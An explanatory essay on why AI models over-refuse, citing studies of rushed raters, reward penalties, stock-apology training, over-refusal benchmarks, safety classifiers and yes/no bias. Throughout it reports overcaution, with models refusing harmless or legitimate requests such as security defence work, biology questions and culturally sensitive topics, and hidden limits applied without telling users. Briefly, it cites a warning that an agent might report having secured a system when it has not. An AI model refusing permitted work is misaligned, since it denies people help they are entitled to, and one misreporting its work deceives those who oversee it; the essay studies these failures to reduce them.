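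In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times to train better reward models. Their method treats a rater's faster choices as stronger preferences and learns larger score differences from them. It worked on simulated data, but in real comparisons by 227 crowd workers, response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. Agreement between raters was more useful, and improved accuracy on a separate test by three percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect the times were misleading because workers also had to fill in other fields about each pair.

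The method could backfire if hurried raters do prefer refusals. It would treat those quick choices as strong preferences and widen the refusal's lead.

He and colleagues also got disappointing results from records of clicks, pauses and scrolling. They gave language models examples of a rater's past judgements and asked them to predict that rater's next one. With the judgements alone, the models were right about harmlessness 48.9% of the time. Adding the records lowered this to 45.7%. Such records evidently don't reveal much about why someone chose an answer, at least in the detailed form they used.

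### Testing time limits directly

No study appears to have assigned raters different time limits and measured how often they preferred a refusal to a full answer. The test would be simple. Each pair would contain one refusal and one full answer, and some of the requests would be harmful. The explanations predict different patterns when the limit gets shorter:

| What hurry does | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
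|---|---|---|
| Makes refusal the safe choice | More raters prefer the refusal | More raters prefer the refusal |
| Makes raters miss harm | Little change | Fewer raters prefer the refusal |
| Makes raters guess | Preferences move towards an even split | Preferences move towards an even split |

Half the raters should judge which answer is more helpful and half which is less harmful, to test whether the question determines which shortcut they take. Some harmful details should come late in the full answer, in text that readers often skip. Researchers should also include pairs in which the refusal is long and the full answer is short. Otherwise, they could not tell whether raters prefer refusals or prefer whatever is quicker to read.

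Two time limits, two questions and two kinds of request would make eight groups of labels. Detecting a change from 40% to 50% with the usual 80% probability takes about 390 labels per group, or 3,120 in all. At a minute each, that is 52 hours of rating, which would cost $780 at the $15 median hourly wage in the survey of data workers. A good study would need more labels, because one rater's labels tend to resemble each other, but it would still cost very little compared with training a chatbot.

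Researchers could start on some of this with data from Aroyo and colleagues, who published the time each person spent on each conversation. They could compare each rater's faster and slower judgements of conversations whose expert label is "unsafe". This could show whether speed and leniency go together, but it would not prove that speed causes leniency, since raters choose their own pace.

### Asking more of raters before a risky answer wins

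If raters choose too many harmful answers, a developer could make choosing a risky answer take more effort. A rater who chose the full answer about ibuprofen would have to write a reason or get a second rater to agree, while choosing the refusal would still take one click.

Raters may choose the refusal to save themselves the work. In the earlier example, careful raters preferred the full answer 60% of the time. If a quarter of those choices switched to the refusal because of the extra writing, the full answer would win only 45% of the time. The score difference would become +0.20, the same as with hurried raters, so a measure meant to correct careless rating would by itself have produced the tilt towards refusal.

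Requiring a second rater to agree has a similar effect even if everyone reads carefully. If two independent raters each have a 60% chance of preferring the full answer, both prefer it only 36% of the time. If the refusal wins in every other case, the reward model learns to score it 0.58 higher than the full answer. With a majority vote of three raters, the full answer would instead win about 65% of the time, in line with what most raters prefer.

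The second-rater rule looks much better for clearly harmful requests. If each rater wrongly prefers the full answer 10% of the time, two independent raters both do so only 1% of the time. The rule therefore makes sense only for requests that are likely to be harmful, and someone should decide which requests those are before the raters see the answers.

Another reason to be more wary of unequal effort here than in approval prompts is that a preference label is a measurement, and the developer decides later how to use it. An approval decides whether an action runs, so a bias towards caution can prevent a disaster immediately. With preference labels, a developer who considers an unsafe answer fifty times as bad as a needless refusal can apply that weight when training the model, and everyone involved can see the number and change it. If the caution instead comes from thousands of raters avoiding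 paperwork, nobody knows how large it is, and a developer who also applies the weight counts the same concern twice.

Asking raters for reasons whichever answer they prefer avoids most of these problems, and it need not take long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight the parts of two answers that they liked or disliked and tick boxes to say why. This took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds needed just to choose the better answer. The answers were long and the questions deliberately difficult, so annotators had to read closely with either method.

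The percentage would be larger for easier tasks. The same 36 extra seconds would lengthen one of He and colleagues' 56-second judgements by about two thirds, although short answers contain less to highlight. If a rater's three-minute limit stays the same, 36 seconds of highlighting leaves a fifth less time for reading. Longer explanations take far more time. He and colleagues' annotators took about five minutes per pair to explain their choices aloud while watching a replay of their own work.

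Reasons can be useful in training, whereas in an approval prompt they often go unread. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model rewrite the passages that annotators had highlighted as ones they disliked, then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. In comparisons by human judges, the resulting model scored 169 points higher than one trained on plain choices between answers, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval was wide, from 4 to 247 points. The gain came from the rewriting, so it doesn't show that highlighting made people better at choosing between the original answers. None of the work concerned dangerous requests.

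For the ibuprofen question, it might be most useful to ask raters to highlight the exact words that decided their choice. Raters who prefer the full answer would highlight the dose and confirm that they checked it, while those who prefer the refusal would highlight the mistake in the full answer or the part of the request that makes any answer unsafe. Either choice would then require some reading, and a second rater could check the highlighted words much faster than they could judge the pair from scratch.

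## When does a model's default of refusing become overcaution?

When a parent asks about a child's ibuprofen dose, the chatbot itself either answers or refuses, and training can reliably reward refusing. Refusing is useful caution when a request is dangerous enough. It becomes overcaution when the request only sounds dangerous, or when its risk is too small to justify the harm of refusing.

### How training makes refusing the easy answer

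The approval threshold $B/(B+H)$ also applies in training, with the developer's penalties in place of the real losses. If a harmful answer loses 50 points and a needless refusal loses 1, a model scores best by refusing any request with more than a 2% chance of harm. If a needless refusal loses only 0.1 points, the threshold drops to 0.2%. If it loses nothing, the model scores best by refusing every request that has any chance of harm.

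A developer can end up in that last case by accident, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) criticise several well-known safety benchmarks for this reason.

Refusing also takes less skill than helping. The same apology fits every harmful request, and a grader can recognise it at a glance, but a useful answer about ibuprofen has to get the dose right. Hurried human raters may make overcaution worse if they prefer refusals.

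Training a model to begin refusals with a stock apology seems to cause some needless refusals. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four small open models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, varying only the sample answers to the harmful requests. One set of answers began with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave reasons, while the other gave only the reasons. After training with the stock sentence, one model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on reasons alone explained how, but still declined to explain how to blow up a house.

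These are the results for two of the models on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous and a set of harmful ones:

| Sample answers in training | Llama: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Mistral: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 61% | 2% | 51% | 0% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 6% | 25% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 20% | 5% | 17% | 8% |

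Kim and Kim conclude that stock sentences teach a model to react to superficial features of a request. A model trained on the same apology after every harmful request can learn to apologize whenever a phrase like "blow up" appears. Giving a reason that names the action ties the refusal to what the person wants to do. Even moving the stock sentence to the end of the answer cut Llama's needless refusals from 61% to 40%.

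Dropping the stock sentence let through some harm. If a harmful answer is fifty times as bad as a needless refusal, training on reasons alone is still better for Llama as long as fewer than about 14% of dangerous-sounding requests are really harmful. For Mistral, the threshold is about 8%. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, $d'$, rose from about 1.8 to 2.6. Mistral's rose only from 2.3 to 2.4, so it mostly just became more likely to answer. Commercial models go through far more training than this, so the effect may not be the same size in them.

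A model can also refuse questions it could answer well. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. In one open model with 32 billion parameters, the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions, on topics such as gay rights and domestic violence, rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7% over three successive stages of training. The answers it did give did not become less accurate.

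Zahraei and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that models assigned to the possible survey answers when they refused. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the views of people in the country, these probabilities scored 0.718, slightly better than the 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. The difference is small, and the refused questions may have been easier to predict, but the result counts against the idea that models refuse because they don't know the answer. The rise in refusals on sensitive questions isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 refused them hardly more often than harmless ones.

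### What published refusal rates leave out

Researchers began to measure over-refusal systematically with tests such as XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 harmful ones for comparison. OR-Bench, from the same year, used language models to produce about 80,000 such harmless requests. In its results, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones.

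The strongest models now do much better on requests of this sort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results on harmful and harmless requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model without instructions, as outside developers can use it, and again with the standing instructions it receives on the claude.ai website:

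| Model | Harmful help, no instructions | Harmful help, claude.ai | Needless refusals, no instructions | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The website's instructions mostly made Opus 5 less ready to say yes. With them, $c$ fell from 0.67 to 0.21, but $d'$ went only from about 4.9 to 4.8, so the model got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. These figures are approximate because Anthropic counts a safe answer to a harmful request as a success even if the model didn't refuse. Being less ready to say yes is still worthwhile. If harmful help is fifty times as bad as a needless refusal, Fable 5.1's instructions are worth having once more than about 0.14% of sensitive requests are harmful.

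The rates are low partly because Anthropic chose test requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and real requests are often neither. A search found no comparable figures for the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

The rates also leave out the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside its strongest models. When a classifier flags a biology or cybersecurity request to Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5, the previous version, with almost all biology queries blocked. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that the less capable model took over on about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly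 science questions.

Yet Fable 5 refused only 0.59% of harmless requests on claude.ai in Anthropic's test, which left out the classifiers. Both results can be correct, but a biology student using the product would have seen results much closer to those Vals AI reported. To be useful, an over-refusal rate has to cover the whole system, including the classifiers.

Anthropic has since made these classifiers more precise. An August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier blocks less defensive work than Fable 5's did, but Anthropic reports that it still blocks more than Opus 5's does.

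People can report needless refusals only if they notice them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also limited the model's usefulness for developing advanced AI models, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes, without telling users when the limits applied. In an apology that Willison published in June 2026, Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower because nobody can probe them, and so cause very few needless refusals. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see when a weaker model took over. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that somebody soon complains about a wrong refusal. This argument fails when limits are hidden, because a user who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

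### When defenders sound like attackers

Computer security is hard for any model that judges requests by their wording, because defenders have to discuss the same techniques as attackers. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The requests were all legitimate, so none of the refusals were needed.

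Three models released in 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too vague to use as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

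Campbell and colleagues also found that students who stated their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for other students. The statements themselves seem to have caused some of these refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests. Students may also have been more likely to explain themselves when a request was delicate, which could account for some of the difference.

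The numbers behind this finding are small. The percentages imply that only about 6% of the requests, or roughly 130, stated an authorisation, so removing the statements reversed about ten refusals. Campbell and colleagues' highest reported rate, 50% for requests that both stated an authorisation and used alarming words, appears to come from about ten requests.

Campbell and colleagues see the result as a failure to take authorisation into account. But anyone can claim to be authorised, and a model can't check the claim. Suppose 1% of security requests come from attackers, and that half of attackers' requests claim authorisation, compared with 6% of defenders' requests. About 8% of the requests with a claim would then be malicious, compared with about 0.5% of those without. If a model should refuse when the chance of malice is above 2%, it would be right to refuse requests that claim authorisation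 and help with those that don't. Nobody knows whether attackers claim authorisation that often, and the competition data can't show it because they include no attackers' requests to the models.

Newer models may instead not be cautious enough. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

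A better solution is to check the claim outside the conversation. Anthropic runs verification programmes for security and life science professionals, and those it has vetted can use its models with fewer restrictions. This makes approval harder to get, but the effort goes into proving something relevant, and a defender has to do it only once. It doesn't help someone who needs to respond to an attack immediately and hasn't applied.

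An automated defender has even fewer ways to get around a needless refusal than a student, who can reword a question or look up the answer elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report that it has secured a system when it hasn't.

### Do models prefer to say no?

A model could also lean towards refusal because it favours inaction (omission bias), or the word "no", whatever the subject. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with those of people in the United States. When a dilemma set the greater good against a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more strongly than people did.

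Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. A model could therefore advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and in favour of it when asked whether to refrain. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), compares models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots. The biases probably came from that training.

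A model's bias towards answering "no" can distort its reviews of an agent's actions. Suppose a developer asks a model whether an agent should be allowed to delete `old-results`, and it answers yes 30% of the time. When asked instead whether someone should stop the deletion, it answers yes 20% of the time, which amounts to allowing the deletion 80% of the time. The model would seem cautious to a developer who asked only the first question and lax to one who asked only the second. Averaging the two approval rates, 30% and 80%, cancels out the effect of the wording and gives 55%.

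Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were also highly sensitive to superficial changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to find out where the "no" bias comes from. Huang separately varied three things: whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels. Each bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias.

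The largest apparent "no" bias in the study was −0.91, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. Of this, −0.70 came from a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a bias towards the option printed last. With neutral labels, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed, so its "no" bias came from the wording and order of the options rather than from moral caution.

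Several newer models were instead biased towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed, which an ordinary test would miss. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 when Huang reversed the question in the usual way, but with neutral labels it leaned towards agreement by 0.42. Presumably a tendency to answer "no" had hidden this bias. More reasoning reduced it to 0.22. If a model like this reviewed an agent's actions, it might be too ready to approve them.

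Huang's results don't explain away the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, because none of these biases concerns the difference between acting and doing nothing. Neither study directly measures how often models refuse ordinary requests, since the dilemmas were about sacrifice, redistribution and assisted dying.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to let a model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify it. Two models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of these classifications. The answers also matched the views the models expressed on a numerical scale.

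### How people respond when an AI declines

A refusal can change how people treat the AI's later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. One group always received advice. For the other group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, though they chose the two decisions at random.

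Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. People who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the AI's recommendation 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes declined to give advice earlier, and 38.2% if it had not. Other people switched slightly less often after it had declined (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of comparing the AI's recommendations with their own judgement, and that they get a rest when it occasionally makes no recommendation.

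However, the group that always received advice may have had a particular reason to be irritated. On two decisions, the AI recommended a second good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding unhelpful advice rather than from silence itself.

These people were also free to make the decision themselves, and the message didn't suggest they had asked for something improper. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which safety refusals frustrated users. The experiment gives some support for an AI that openly declines when it has little to add, but not for one that treats harmless questions as suspicious. An AI of the second kind might put off people with less confidence in their own skill, who may also have the most trouble finding the answer elsewhere.

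### Partial help instead of yes or no

Developers' policies now treat refusing as a choice with downsides. Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It also absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, and notes that Claude can always obey all of these prohibitions by refusing.

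The constitution's prohibitions limit what Claude itself does and don't require it to prevent harm by others, so refusing can never break one. But a refusal can still be a bad answer. Because refusing is always permissible under the prohibitions, a model might treat every request near a prohibited subject as if it were prohibited. The constitution guards against this by reserving the prohibitions for flagrant cases and having Claude weigh costs and benefits in the rest.

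With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI tried to give models a middle option between full compliance and refusal, which is to help with only the safe part of a request. Its safe-completion training focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the request should be refused. If a student asks how a piece of malware survives a restart, the model can explain the mechanism and how to remove the malware without writing a working copy.

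Suppose a grader multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer gets 0 for safety and so 0 overall, however helpful it is. A flat refusal gets 1 for safety but perhaps 0.1 for helpfulness. An explanation that leaves out the dangerous steps might get 1 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, which makes it the best answer. Refusing scores best only when the model can't safely say anything more useful.

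Partial help can also enable harm. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without standing instructions, the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. In one case it refused to name a dose for injecting a drug but described how to make an injection safer. Under its strict grading, Anthropic counted many such answers as harmful even though they discouraged drug use. A health worker might consider the same answer good practice, since someone who is going to inject anyway is better off doing it safely.

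Passing a request to a weaker model is another kind of partial help. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful, a needless block loses only a fifth of the benefit. With $B$ at 0.2 instead of 1 and $H$ still at 50, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%, so a developer can reasonably block more requests than if blocking meant giving no answer. This argument doesn't apply where the weaker model is of little use, as may be the case for specialised research.

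### When a hard yes is still right

The case for refusing by default is strongest when misuse could kill many people, the model could provide help unavailable elsewhere, and the request's wording doesn't reveal what the person intends. Anthropic argues that some biology requests meet all three conditions. Its tests suggest that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities they could not get elsewhere. But medical researchers also need to work with hazardous material. They have to grow dangerous germs to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from a toxic part of snake venom.

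Even a very rare danger can justify many refusals. Suppose one biology request in ten million would help someone build a weapon, and each needless refusal wastes half an hour. Refusing all ten million wastes about 570 years, or roughly eight lifetimes. On these invented numbers, refusing everything is worthwhile if answering the dangerous request would cause more than about eight deaths on average.

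But a refusal that delays a new treatment does far more harm than the loss of half an hour. The people who would have benefited suffer, and they will never know that a chatbot's refusal played a part. Refusing everything is also hard to defend once a classifier can separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says its updated classifier still generally catches dangerous biology requests, so most of the refusals the update removed probably did little for safety. Some of them were refusals to answer questions about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic defends the earlier refusals by saying that the only alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

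The ibuprofen question meets none of the conditions for making approval harder than refusal. The dose is printed on the packet, so refusing doesn't keep it from a malicious person. Refusing may, however, leave a child in pain or lead a parent to guess and give the wrong amount. A wrong answer could be dangerous, so the model should check the dose and ask which product the parent has instead of refusing.

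Needless refusals affect some users more than others. In Zahraei and colleagues' tests, models refused sensitive questions about Palestine 35.2% of the time, more often than for any other country, although the answers they did give about Palestine were the most accurate. In security, needless refusals hinder defenders who have to use an approved commercial model, while attackers can switch to an open model without safeguards. A refusal protects people only to the extent that the attacker needs that particular model, so the case for making approval take more effort than refusal weakens as comparable help becomes available elsewhere.
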